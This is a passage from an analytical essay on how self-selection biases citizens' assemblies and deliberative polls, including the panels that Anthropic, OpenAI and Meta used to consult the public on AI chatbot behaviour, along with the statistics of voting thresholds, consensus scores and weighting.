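James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, replies that minipublics are meant to report considered opinion, not the raw opinion that an ordinary poll can measure more cheaply. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for replacing the state pension with individually invested funds fell from 69% to 29% after participants discussed the risk of investing for their own retirement. Fishkin compares this to a jury that votes before and after a trial, where nobody would want the first vote to decide the verdict.

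Lafont and Fishkin largely agree about what happens in a minipublic. They disagree about whether a government may act on a view that the public does not hold but would hold if it deliberated. Fishkin's defence is the more vulnerable to self-selection, and he accepts that deliberation by an unrepresentative group reveals little about what the whole population would think.

### How far discussion moves opinions

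Comparisons with people who did not deliberate suggest that discussion changes minds. In a Europe-wide deliberative poll in 2009, the participants' average opinion changed significantly on a wide range of subjects, but a control group's did not. The news is therefore unlikely to have caused the change.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examined four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, including one on AI chatbots that Meta commissioned. The polls each had between 393 and 962 American participants and together covered 65 proposals. Discussion reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 10.

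The researchers then had 4,088 people from an opt-in panel talk to AI models. Three quarters discussed some of the same proposals, and a randomly chosen quarter talked about travel. Opinions on a proposal tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but only among people who had discussed the proposals. People chatting alone with a model have no other members to please or follow, so some of the movement in the polls probably came from information about the issue. Another group might well have moved the same way. The models and the polls' briefing papers may also have leaned the same way.

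The conversations with AI did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Talking to people who disagree may be what narrows the gap, but the polls also took far longer than the AI conversations, which averaged ten minutes.

The spread of opinion on a panel (how much members differ from one another) can narrow while its skew (how far their average lies from the public's) grows. If 72.5% of a panel supports a rule at the start, compared with 48% of the public, a rise to 90% would reduce disagreement within the panel but widen its gap with the public.

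The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns in *On a danger of deliberative democracy* that people who already lean one way tend to take a more extreme position in the same direction after talking to one another. He calls this group polarization. In an assembly, it would worsen any skew the members started with.

Deliberative polls do not generally show this pattern. Their small groups have moved towards the middle of the scale slightly more often than towards the nearer extreme. Balanced briefings, trained moderators and the presence of people on both sides probably help. But self-selection can remove one side, which makes a panel more like the groups Sunstein worries about. The results from deliberative polls are therefore least reassuring for an assembly that hardly any opponents agreed to join.

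Moving towards the middle does not necessarily bring a panel closer to the public. If 85% of the public and 65% of the panel initially supported a rule, a shift towards 50% on the panel would widen the gap.

Self-selection may also affect how much a panel's members change their opinions. In a review of opinion change in assemblies, Lindell notes studies in which people who knew less changed their opinions more. Volunteers tend to be better educated, and if they also know more about the topic, they may change their minds less than the public would.

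Deliberation might also push people in a particular political direction, whoever they are. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) collected 65 survey statements on which participants in deliberative polls had significantly changed their views. Coders who did not know the study's purpose rated how liberal or conservative each statement was. These ratings had almost no correlation with the direction of change (0.02), so participants had not moved consistently to the left or the right.

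Opinion shifted weakly towards cosmopolitan statements (a correlation of 0.21) and egalitarian ones (0.17). Gastil and colleagues also report a shift towards collectivist statements, but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements could easily be chance. They had no data on statements where opinion did not change, and their sample was too small to detect modest effects. They could have missed a slight political shift, but probably not a large one.

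### Whether an 80% rule protects the result

Several guides for organisers advise that a recommendation should need about 80% of the panel's votes to pass. Some defenders of minipublics present this as protection against an unrepresentative panel. If 80% of members support a proposal, that figure could be 30 points higher than support among the public and half of the public would still agree. The guides give other reasons, such as ensuring that most members stand behind the report. Officials can also make commitments based on the threshold. Elstub and Khoban report that the mayor of Gdańsk promised to carry out any recommendation that won more than 80%.

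The formula used earlier to test assumptions about refusers can show how much protection the rule gives. If members voted according to the opinions they arrived with, an 80% vote would correspond to 50% of the public when supporters were four times as willing to join as everyone else. A 75% vote would correspond to 50% at a ratio of three. On views about wealth at Austria's Good Council, where the ratio was about two, 80% of the panel would have meant 67% of the public. The rule would therefore have been enough to ensure majority public support there, but not at a ratio above 20, as for climate concern among Climate Assembly UK's volunteers.

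Chance reduces this protection. A vote of 32 out of 40 has a margin of error of about 12 points. At the lower end of that range, there is no longer a majority among the public if supporters are only about twice as willing to join as opponents.

This calculation covers only the opinions that members bring with them. Spada and Peixoto's main objection is that members vote after a discussion that depended on who was there. In the example of people who rely on chatbots because they cannot easily see a doctor, suppose a panel without any of them backs the refusal rule by 34 votes to 6, or 85%. If one such person had been there and persuaded ten of the supporters to vote against it, the vote would have been 24 to 16, or 60%. A high threshold cannot reveal that this person's argument was missing, because the proposal passes the threshold only when nobody makes the argument.

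The rule also blocks proposals that the public supports. If 70% of the public favoured a change and a perfectly representative panel of 40 voted without discussion, the proposal would reach 80% only about 11% of the time, so a failed proposal is weak evidence of public opposition. Spada and Peixoto argue that supermajority rules favour the status quo and may lead members to drop radical ideas and settle for shallow agreement. They have no direct evidence from assemblies that the rule makes proposals less radical. They also worry that such rules discourage minorities and people who doubt their own influence from taking part.

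If a company asks a panel whether to change how its AI system behaves, and a change needs 80% support, the company's existing choice would stay in place even if 79% of members wanted to replace it. The threshold is a reasonable way to avoid acting on a narrow and possibly accidental majority, but the organiser should also publish the votes on failed proposals.

### Assemblies compared with later popular votes

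Voters sometimes decide the same question that an assembly has considered, which allows a rough check on the assembly's conclusion. Webb (2025), in *Citizens’ Assemblies*, a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange, found that the public rejected the assembly's recommendation in 58% of cases. Assemblies took a more progressive position than voters in 15 of 17 cases (88%), by 25 percentage points on average.

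The rejection rate is the weaker of the findings in the report, which Policy Exchange subtitled *Less Accurate Than Tossing a Coin?* If the 58% refers to the same 17 cases, voters rejected ten recommendations, and a fair coin would produce ten or more rejections almost a third of the time. A yes-or-no outcome is also a crude measure, because 52% support in an assembly and 49% among voters counts as a failure, while 95% and 55% counts as a success.

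The consistent direction of the gap is much harder to dismiss. If each case were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 15 out of 17 being more progressive would be about 1 in 850. Cases from the same country or assembly are not fully independent, so the real odds are less extreme. Still, group effects like those Spada and Peixoto describe should push some panels left and others right, so they cannot easily explain such a one-sided result.

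Webb included assemblies whose recommendations later went to a popular vote, which are unusual. Elstub and Khoban note that Irish voters approved recommendations on abortion and same-sex marriage, but that most other recommendations from Ireland's assemblies were not acted on. Governments may skip referendums on uncontroversial proposals, so the sample may contain too many questions on which assemblies and voters disagree. Deciding which answer is more progressive also takes some judgement, and is easier for abortion than for a voting system.

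Policy Exchange argues that Parliament should settle contentious questions about conflicting rights, so it has a position in this debate. But Webb argues that the groups' composition and dynamics cause problems even when organisers act with integrity, and he does not accuse organisers of rigging assemblies.

The gap between an assembly and a referendum can arise at three stages:

assembly vote − referendum vote = (members on arrival − public at that time) + (assembly vote − members on arrival) + (public at that time − referendum vote)

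The first bracket contains self-selection and chance differences in who was drawn. The second contains the effects of discussion and evidence. The third contains everything that happens outside the assembly, including the campaign and turnout. Three invented cases show how the same 25-point gap could come almost entirely from any one bracket.

| Support for the proposal | Mostly selection | Mostly discussion | Mostly campaign and turnout |
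|---|---|---|---|
| Public when the assembly starts | 50% | 50% | 72% |
| Members on arrival | 72% | 52% | 72% |
| Assembly's final vote | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Referendum | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, the assembly misrepresented the public from the start. In the second, it may have reached the kind of considered view Fishkin is looking for, one that voters would share if they had gone through the same process. In the third, it represented the public accurately when it met, but voters later changed their minds or did not turn out. Comparing the final votes is not enough to distinguish these cases.

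Selection could plausibly produce a gap this large, since a ratio of three, not far above the Good Council's, would turn an evenly split public into a panel with 75% on one side. Selection could also explain why the gap is nearly always in the same direction, if progressive people are generally more willing to join assemblies. The evidence on volunteers for climate assemblies suggests that they are, though it covers only one subject.

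Discussion is a less convincing explanation for the whole gap, because Gastil and colleagues found no general drift to the left in deliberative polls. Their result may not carry over to assemblies, which last longer and ask members to agree on recommendations. The weak egalitarian shift that Gastil and colleagues did find could explain a little of the gap.

The framing of the question could matter more. Public authorities usually set an assembly's agenda, and they seldom convene one to ask whether to keep things as they are. Members then spend weekends hearing about a problem and possible reforms. If most of those reforms are progressive, a panel that becomes keener on change will appear to have moved to the left. The wording can also change between the assembly and the ballot paper. After Irish voters rejected gender-equal language for their constitution in 2024, some commentators blamed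 the assembly behind the proposal, but Spada and Peixoto mention that politicians had mishandled its results.

Campaigns expose voters to party loyalties, advertising and warnings about risk that assembly members may never have encountered in that form. Many voters will not know what the assembly heard, or even that it took place. Elstub and Khoban cite political scientists who point out that British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform had little influence on the wider public. A vote after such a campaign doesn't reliably show what people would decide after weeks of balanced evidence, but it is a real decision by the people who have to live with the result.

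Referendum voters are self-selected too. Suppose 55% of adults support a proposal, but only half of its supporters vote, compared with 70% of its opponents. The proposal then loses with 47% of the vote. Referendum turnout is many times higher than the acceptance rate for assembly invitations, so self-selection can distort the result less, but it could still account for several points of the gap.

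Organisers could separate these explanations by asking the same question of the public when the assembly begins, of members on arrival and of members at the end. Deliberative polls already do most of this. An assembly would need to add one survey and two short questionnaires, though some people would refuse the survey too. Without those figures, Webb's comparison is good evidence that assemblies have tended to be more progressive than voters, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

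## Who has been asked about AI behaviour, and how the answers were used

Consultations on AI behaviour have not been followed by a referendum against which their results could be checked. The best evidence of whom they represent is therefore how the organisers recruited people and what they know about those who didn't take part. AI companies have mostly recruited from opt-in panels, while a Swiss university and a German state parliament have drawn members by lot.

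### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they matched the participants to the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but could not match them on race because they relied on the survey company's records. They do not report what share of the people invited agreed to take part.

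Huang and colleagues also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, by asking whether they had read news articles about it or discussed it with family and friends. A pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure suggests the filter could have excluded roughly four in ten adults.

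People whom the organiser excludes have no chance of taking part, however willing they are, so weighting participants by the inverse of their probability of taking part (1/q) cannot make up for the absence of those excluded. At best, the sample represented Americans who already knew something about generative AI.

Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. They rejected as irrelevant a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so.

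They turned the statements with the broadest support into a constitution and trained two otherwise identical models, one on that constitution and one on Anthropic's own. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

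The public model's answers to political survey questions were slightly less like Americans' own, by 2 or 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public asked for impartiality, which led the model to decline to give an opinion more often. A model can follow people's wishes about how it should behave without sharing their opinions, so comparing its opinions with a national survey is a poor test of whether the recruitment worked.

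### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

In OpenAI's survey of August 2025, about 1,000 people ranked possible answers to contentious requests. OpenAI intended the results to inform the default behaviour of products used around the world. About a third of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. They had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that this and other criteria "introduced selection bias". It describes a wide spread of ages, education and AI use, but mentions no acceptance rate, quotas or weights.

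The language requirement would exclude few people in Britain. In Mexico or Japan, however, people who can comfortably compare four chatbot answers in English are likely to be better educated than average and to have more contact with foreign technology. Matching the Mexican participants to Mexico's population by age and sex would not remove those differences.

OpenAI compared participants' rankings with the Model Spec by instructing a model to rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

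This 80% does not measure participants' approval of the Model Spec, because they did not review it. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the document. People who sign up for a study of chatbots may also be unusually comfortable with how chatbots already behave.

OpenAI sorted the survey's proposals into clarifications, where the Model Spec's principles already fitted what participants wanted but the wording was unclear, and changes of principle, where participants disagreed with the principles themselves. It adopted some proposals for its next release, postponed others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI was less willing to change rules near the top of the document's hierarchy, so the public had most influence over defaults that users can often change.

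In a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers scored new answers using the criteria that participants had written or rated for each request, such as "present both sides" or "warn about legal risks". They then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 newcomers from 31 countries to rank the answers. People in both groups preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

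The similar result among newcomers suggests that the criteria were not peculiar to the people who wrote them. However, the newcomers had also agreed to take part in a study of chatbots, so their answers are weak evidence of what people who decline would prefer. Hitzig and colleagues list "opt-in selection" among the factors that shaped the pool, and they do not claim that the results describe people in general.

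OpenAI has released the survey data, which could help show whether age, sex or education predicts how people want a chatbot to answer. The *CoVal* analysis concerns the criteria and does not break preferences down by these traits, so it provides no evidence that demographic quotas would balance a panel's views on AI behaviour.

### The 2023 Meta forum

Meta's forums are deliberative polls run with Stanford University, and the one held in October 2023 has the most detailed recruitment figures of any company exercise on AI. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Of these, 5,476 were interested in joining a weekend of online discussion about chatbots. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. In the end, 1,545 people took part (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community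 Forum Results Analysis*).

Chang and colleagues report that 9.4% of the people surveyed took part. This slightly understates willingness, because more than a quarter of the interested people never received an invitation. If everyone interested had been invited and had turned up at the same rate, about 13% of those surveyed would have taken part. Both figures are well above the 4% median for minipublics in the OECD database, but YouGov, like the organisers of the Brexit assembly, measured participation only among people who had already joined a panel and answered a survey.

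*Beyond Polarization* reports that participants were paid, and Meta describes help with technology, internet access and childcare for people who need it. These measures may have widened participation, but only among people on YouGov's panel.

YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, and also by race in the United States. Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and conclude that the weighted results apply to each country's general population. That conclusion depends on the within-group assumption, and the forum's figures on chatbot use cast doubt on it.

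Before the discussions, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew report from May 2023, five months before the forum, which found that most Americans had heard of ChatGPT but few had tried it. Use was growing quickly, but it is very unlikely to have risen from "few" to 60% by October. The forum therefore almost certainly overrepresented chatbot users, even after weighting.

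The share of users in the forum matters because American users and non-users disagreed on some of the questions. Users were about 20 percentage points more in favour of humanlike chatbots, and 20 to 30 points more in favour of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. Suppose 25% of American adults were users at the time and the gap on some proposal was 25 points. Having 60% users in the forum instead of 25% would then raise support by 0.35 × 25, or almost 9 points.

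Chang and colleagues stress that users and non-users generally held similar views across the four countries, and that most gaps narrowed after discussion. This is reassuring for many of the proposals, but the American gaps narrowed only slightly. The forum also turned some non-users into users, and by the end 71.3% of the American participants had tried a chatbot.

### Who turned up, and who was never compared

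Chang and colleagues use the control group partly to check "attitudinal representativeness", by comparing its opinions with the participants' before the event. Participants and controls differed significantly on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. With 36 proposals in each country, chance alone would produce about two such differences per country.

In Germany, by contrast, participants differed from the control group on 13 of the 36 proposals. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average support for letting informed users have any relationship they like with a chatbot, including a romantic one, was 3.8, compared with 4.8 in the control group. They were also less willing to let chatbots draw on a user's online activity (4.0 against 5.0), and more supportive of chatbots that rely on globally recognised authorities such as the World Health Organization.

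If YouGov assigned interested people to the two groups at random, most of these German differences probably come from who attended. About 60% of the Germans invited did not take part, while about 19% of the controls did not finish. So even among people who had said they were interested, those who attended for a weekend seem to have been more cautious about some uses of AI. Their caution would work against the effect of having too many chatbot users, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

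The comparison cannot detect self-selection at the earlier stage, because everyone in both groups had expressed interest. It leaves out the 10,868 people who answered YouGov's survey but did not express interest. Ciesla writes in *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling* that the control group is mainly meant to show that the discussions caused the changes in opinion. The group serves that purpose well but is much less suited to showing that the people discussing AI resembled the public.

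Two of the forum's researchers and a colleague have studied recruitment more closely. In *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone call it an open question what types of people accept invitations to minipublics. They compare participants recruited in successive waves of invitations to learn who was easy or hard to recruit, and whether the two groups behaved differently in the discussions. This comparison can reveal differences among people who eventually took part but, like late replies to a survey, it is a poor guide to people who never did.

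If YouGov's first survey asked everyone about chatbot use and trust, the organisers could compare the 5,476 interested people with the rest at almost no extra cost.

### What Meta did with the results

In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says the forum guided features that notify users about what the AI is doing, informed the company's approach to what chatbots remember, and helped a team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents. These are Meta's own claims, and they describe influence on strategy more than specific changes that an outsider could check. Meta is more specific about an earlier forum on harassment in virtual reality, which it says played a direct role in a feature that automatically detects speech in public worlds.

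Meta reports "an overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use people's past conversations as long as users know about it. Self-selection is unlikely to have created this result. Before discussion, average support ranged from 6.9 out of 10 in the United States to 7.9 in Brazil. Even if American non-users rated the idea one point lower than users did and made up 75% of the public, compared with about 40% of the forum, the American average would fall only to about 6.5.

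The result for the proposal on romantic relationships could change much more easily depending on who was asked. The American average was 4.4, just below the middle of the scale, and users' and non-users' answers differed widely. A company would have much better reason to treat the first result as the public's view than this one.

In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part in a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) treats the forum as five separate deliberations and mentions a control group of 1,033. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations if users have control, and they preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones.

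Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* is unclear about its target population. It describes the forum as gathering feedback from "Meta's users", then concludes that "the public in these regions" supports personalised AI. In a country where many people don't use Meta's products, one sample could not represent both groups.

Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in the industry-wide forum of November 2025. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Stanford FSI calls the samples nationally representative, but its announcement gives no acceptance rate. Meta lists the findings but doesn't name a product that changed because of them.

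Many people can drop out before a forum's final survey. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that in another Indian forum, 1,068 people answered the first survey, 570 were in the deliberating and control groups, and 271 completed the final survey. The opinions after deliberation therefore come from about a quarter of the people who answered the first survey.

### Assemblies on AI drawn by lot

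In French-speaking Switzerland, organisers surveyed people about AI, then chose assembly members from those who replied. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter with a link to a questionnaire and an offer to join a four-day assembly. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), a report by the technical university that hosted the assembly, 734 people answered and 177 of them volunteered, or 24% of respondents and 2.5% of those invited.

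The organisers then held a weighted lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the 40 members would match the targets as closely as possible.

| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-wing (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
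| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

By these percentages, about 74 respondents placed themselves on the right, and 11 of them (15%) volunteered. Among everyone else who gave a position, 150 out of 589 (25%) volunteered. They were about 1.7 times as likely to volunteer as people on the right, though with only 11 right-wing volunteers the true ratio could be quite different. The surplus from Vaud probably arose because the assembly met there.

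The lottery made the share of graduates lower than it was among the respondents and partly restored the share of people on the right. But just three members, 8.1% of those who gave a political position, were on the right, and they came from the minority of right-wing respondents who wanted to attend.

The survey also covered AI use, trust and worries, so the organisers know what 557 people who declined the assembly think about AI. Few organisers have such information. The report compares the three groups on region, education and politics, but not on their answers about AI, which would be the most useful comparison.

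Even that comparison would leave out the 90% of recipients who did not answer the letter. The EPFL AI Center suggests that the technical subject may have discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI. Only 13% of respondents had used no AI tool in the past year, and the share among all recipients could well be higher.

Trust in the organiser may have affected replies too. Among respondents, 57% had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The letter came from a university's AI centre, and people who distrust universities had less reason to answer it. One of the assembly's 20 proposals was long-term funding for research, which is the kind of proposal that a shortage of such people would affect most.

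The Swiss assembly addressed its proposals to politicians and society at large. They included a federal AI office and labels for work created by humans. An assembly in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had a more direct link to lawmakers, because the state parliament had commissioned it. Its 80 members met on eight days between April and June 2026 to discuss how AI and other digital technology could help people who are old, ill or in need of care. All members of parliament were due to debate the recommendations before a committee considered them.

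*Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* reports that the organisers invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over and balanced the members by age, gender, origin, education and size of community. The article does not include the number of volunteers. At least 1.6% of the people invited had to accept to fill the 80 seats, but the organisers could have had barely enough volunteers or several hundred.

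One member, a care worker named Eva Dalyan, first thought her invitation was a joke because she had not been to university and had nothing to do with politics. She worried that she would be out of place, but soon felt that she belonged. Her first reaction illustrates the lack of confidence that Jacquet found among Belgians who refused invitations. Other care workers may have reacted the same way and thrown the letter away.

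The assembly's question may have discouraged a different group, people who think machines have no place in care. The question was how AI can support independent life in old age, which assumes that it can. Such people might have concluded that the organisers had already decided the main point.

### No list of the people affected

The Swiss and German organisers could draw names from lists of residents. No such list exists for everyone who uses a particular AI system, let alone everyone it affects. A company that wants to consult people worldwide about a chatbot therefore cannot give each person a known chance of being invited, and without that it cannot calculate an acceptance rate for that population.

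A company could invite a random sample of account holders from its own records. This would be better than opt-in panels for learning what users think, because the company would know how many people ignored the invitation and how often those people used the product. It could check whether heavy users were more likely to accept, and weight the results accordingly.

But accounts don't match people one to one, because some people have several and others share one or use the model without logging in. Many reach it through another company's app and may not know whose model it is. The records also leave out people who are affected by the system without using it, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with AI. People who tried a chatbot, disliked it and closed their account would be missing too, although their opinions might be especially useful.

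Another approach is to choose a set of countries and recruit separately in each, by lottery where a population register exists and from postal lists elsewhere. Response rates would still vary between countries. In the 2023 Meta forum, 32% of the Brazilians invited took part, compared with 44% of the Spaniards. Many countries would also have no representative.

The organiser would then have to decide how much weight to give each country. India has about four times as many people as the United States. If 70% of Indians and 40% of Americans supported a rule, counting the two countries equally would give 55% support, while counting every person equally would give 64%. Weighting by number of users would give a third figure. If the threshold were 60%, the rule would fail with countries counted equally and pass with people counted equally.

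Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each country in the Meta forum as a separate deliberation. This is statistically sound, but a developer that sets one default for everybody must still combine the countries' results. OpenAI's survey combined them implicitly. About a third of its participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, so American preferences had a large influence on any result that counted participants equally.

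### How a threshold passes on the bias

A developer has to turn many people's answers into one rule, and its method affects how much damage self-selection does. Suppose a company will adopt any view that at least 60% of a panel supports. In the medical-advice example, 70% of the panel with an education quota supports refusal, compared with 48% of the public. The company would therefore adopt refusal as a rule, although most of the public opposes it.

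Neither side would reach 60% on a panel that matched the public, and the company would keep its existing policy. Self-selection has therefore changed how the model behaves, as well as overstating support for the rule. If 68% of the public and 90% of the panel had supported the rule, the panel would have overstated support by the same 22 points, but a panel that matched the public would have led to the same decision.

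If members vote according to the opinions they arrived with, a 60% threshold guarantees that a view that passes has majority public support only if its supporters are at most 1.5 times as willing to take part as other people. If they are twice as willing, which is about the Good Council's ratio on views about wealth, a view held by 43% of the public can pass, and if they are three times as willing, 33% is enough.

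### Consensus between groups

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used a rule designed to protect minorities from the majority. Their software sorted participants into groups according to how they had voted, and found two. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

consensus score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

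A statement supported by 95% of one group and 30% of the other scores only 0.29, even if the first group is much larger. The researchers ranked the statements by this score and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each group if both groups support the statement at the same rate.

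This rule has an advantage when people in one group are reluctant to volunteer. The formula does not include group size, so a group that makes up 30% of the public but only 10% of the participants can still block a statement. In that respect, the rule works like a quota that gives each group equal weight.

The advantage depends on the software putting the reluctant people in a group of their own. Suppose 50 people who distrust AI end up in a group of 500, and all 50 reject a statement that 95% of the other 450 accept. Agreement in that group is still 85.5%. If 90% of the second group agrees, the score is 0.77 and the statement qualifies, even though all 50 rejected it.

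People who never join have no influence at all. In the following invented example, group C refused the invitation.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score without C | Group C agrees | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should remember past conversations | 95% | 90% | 0.86 | 30% | 0.26 |
| The AI should admit when it is unsure | 85% | 86% | 0.73 | 85% | 0.62 |

Without group C, both statements pass the cut-off of 0.723 and the one about memory ranks higher, but including group C reverses their order. Adding a group lowers almost every score, so the researchers' cut-off would also have fallen, but the statement about memory would probably still have lost its place among the 95 ideas.

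High agreement between groups is still evidence about majority opinion. If 85% of participants accept a statement, the public could be evenly split only if supporters were more than five times as willing to join as other people. Self-selection is therefore less likely to produce a principle that most people oppose than one that an absent minority strongly opposes, and the consensus score is meant to prevent the second outcome.

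People who did not take part also could not propose statements. Participants wrote most of the statements, and the screening excluded everyone who had heard nothing about generative AI. If those people would have wanted a simple way to reach a human being, for instance, the rule could have scored that statement only if someone else had proposed it.

### Averages and rankings

When people rate or rank possible answers, the developer usually looks for the one with the best average, so a skewed panel can change which answer that is. For example, if chatbot users prefer a playful answer to some request and non-users prefer a cautious one, the result can depend on how many of each are on the panel.

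| | Users | Non-users | Average if 60% are users | Average if 25% are users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful answer | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cautious answer | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

A panel in which 60% of members are users picks the playful answer, but a public in which 25% are users would prefer the cautious one. If the company trains its model on the panel's choice, the model will learn to give every user the answer that most of the public likes less. An average always produces a winner, unlike a 60% threshold, so a small skew in the panel can decide the result when two answers are close.

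*CoVal* summarises people's criteria in two ways, which treat unusual opinions very differently. The shorter summary keeps up to four criteria for each request, chosen for high average ratings and for being compatible with one another. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. It can omit a criterion that matters greatly to a few of the people who took part.

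The full version keeps conflicting criteria. When scoring an answer, it weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts only twice as much as one that a single person wrote and rated equally highly. This gives a lone dissenter considerable weight, so it matters even more whether that person accepted the invitation. Hitzig and colleagues do not consider any one method of combining preferences uniquely correct, and they released the full data partly so that others could try different ones.

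### The company's own review

After any of these calculations, the developer decides what to adopt. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging one conversation at a time, such as whether a permissive rule could help someone manipulate people on a mass scale. Such a review can catch a bad proposal from a skewed panel, but it can also remove a proposal that the public wants, or let through mainly the ones that suit the company.

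Errors can also arise when people's answers are turned into rules. OpenAI used a researcher and an automated process to infer general rules from participants' rankings and comments, and acknowledges that it did not ask participants to review the final proposals. Someone who preferred a frank answer about one conspiracy theory might not support a general rule favouring frank answers.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) tests a process that looks for points on which different groups agree, uses a language model to turn them into policy clauses, revises the draft with experts and the public, and ends with a vote on the result. The vote can expose a clause that misstates what participants meant. But if the organisers recruit voters in the same way as the original participants, the same kinds of people will be missing from both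 groups. A developer would learn more by putting the finished rules to a fresh random sample that includes some people who declined the first invitation.

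## What a self-selected panel can claim to speak for

A town meeting can claim legitimacy because anyone may attend, and an election because everyone may vote. A minipublic is closed to nearly everyone, so its defenders usually appeal to its resemblance to the public, as Spada and Peixoto point out. Applied to AI, this argument has four premises:

1. The panel matches the population in recorded traits such as age and education.
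2. Because it matches in those traits, it also matches in values.
3. Because it matches in values, its conclusions are those the population would reach through the same process.
4. Because the population would reach those conclusions, they should guide how AI systems behave.

### From matching traits to matching conclusions

Anyone can check the first premise by counting. Some panels fail, as Edmonton's did on education, and a panel that passes may still lack people with particular combinations of traits. But an organiser with a large pool, such as the Dutch climate assembly's more than 4,000 volunteers for 175 seats, can usually get close.

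The second premise depends on the within-group assumption that volunteers hold the same values as people with the same recorded traits who declined. Sweden's food panel had demographic quotas and still differed from the public on 9 of 16 questions. But the French climate convention resembled the public on many questions without any quota for climate views. The premise therefore seems to hold for some questions and fail for others, and a table of members' ages and qualifications doesn't show for which questions it holds.

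Even if members' values match the public's, one panel is a single run of a process that depends on who speaks and what they say. The best reply is that, in the comparison of deliberative polls with conversations between individuals and AI models, opinions tended to move the same way in both. Information therefore probably causes some of the change, whoever takes part. This supports a claim about the direction in which the public would move, but not about the exact percentage or the wording of a text that members wrote together. The comparison also doesn't help if the people who stayed away would have raised something that the briefings left out.

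### From the public's conclusion to a rule for AI

Suppose the first three premises are true, and 80% of the public would conclude after deliberation that a chatbot should report users who mention taking illegal drugs. The other 20% might include most of the people the chatbot would report, and majority support doesn't make the rule fair to them. A defender can reply that parliaments have the same problem, and that constitutions deal with it by protecting some rights from majorities. This is a good reply, but somebody must then decide in advance which questions the panel may settle.

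Some questions may also be unsuitable for an assembly because of the knowledge they require. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends assemblies for stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and for judging whether institutions acted legitimately. It advises against asking them why an AI system failed, since that takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. It proposes that in an emergency, officials act within limits an assembly has already set.

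This division is sensible, but values and technical facts are often hard to separate. Whether a model should answer a question about viruses depends partly on how much the answer would help an attacker. Members would have to rely on experts to judge that, and whoever chose the experts would strongly influence the rule.

People who were not on the panel may also ask why they should accept its conclusions. Ballange (2024) asks whether people should trust a minipublic that favours raising the retirement age simply because they trust the method, however little they know about it. Lafont, as described earlier, thinks citizens have no good reason to defer in this way. Chatbot users are in a weaker position than citizens, because voters can remove a government that followed a panel's bad advice, while users can only complain or switch to another product.

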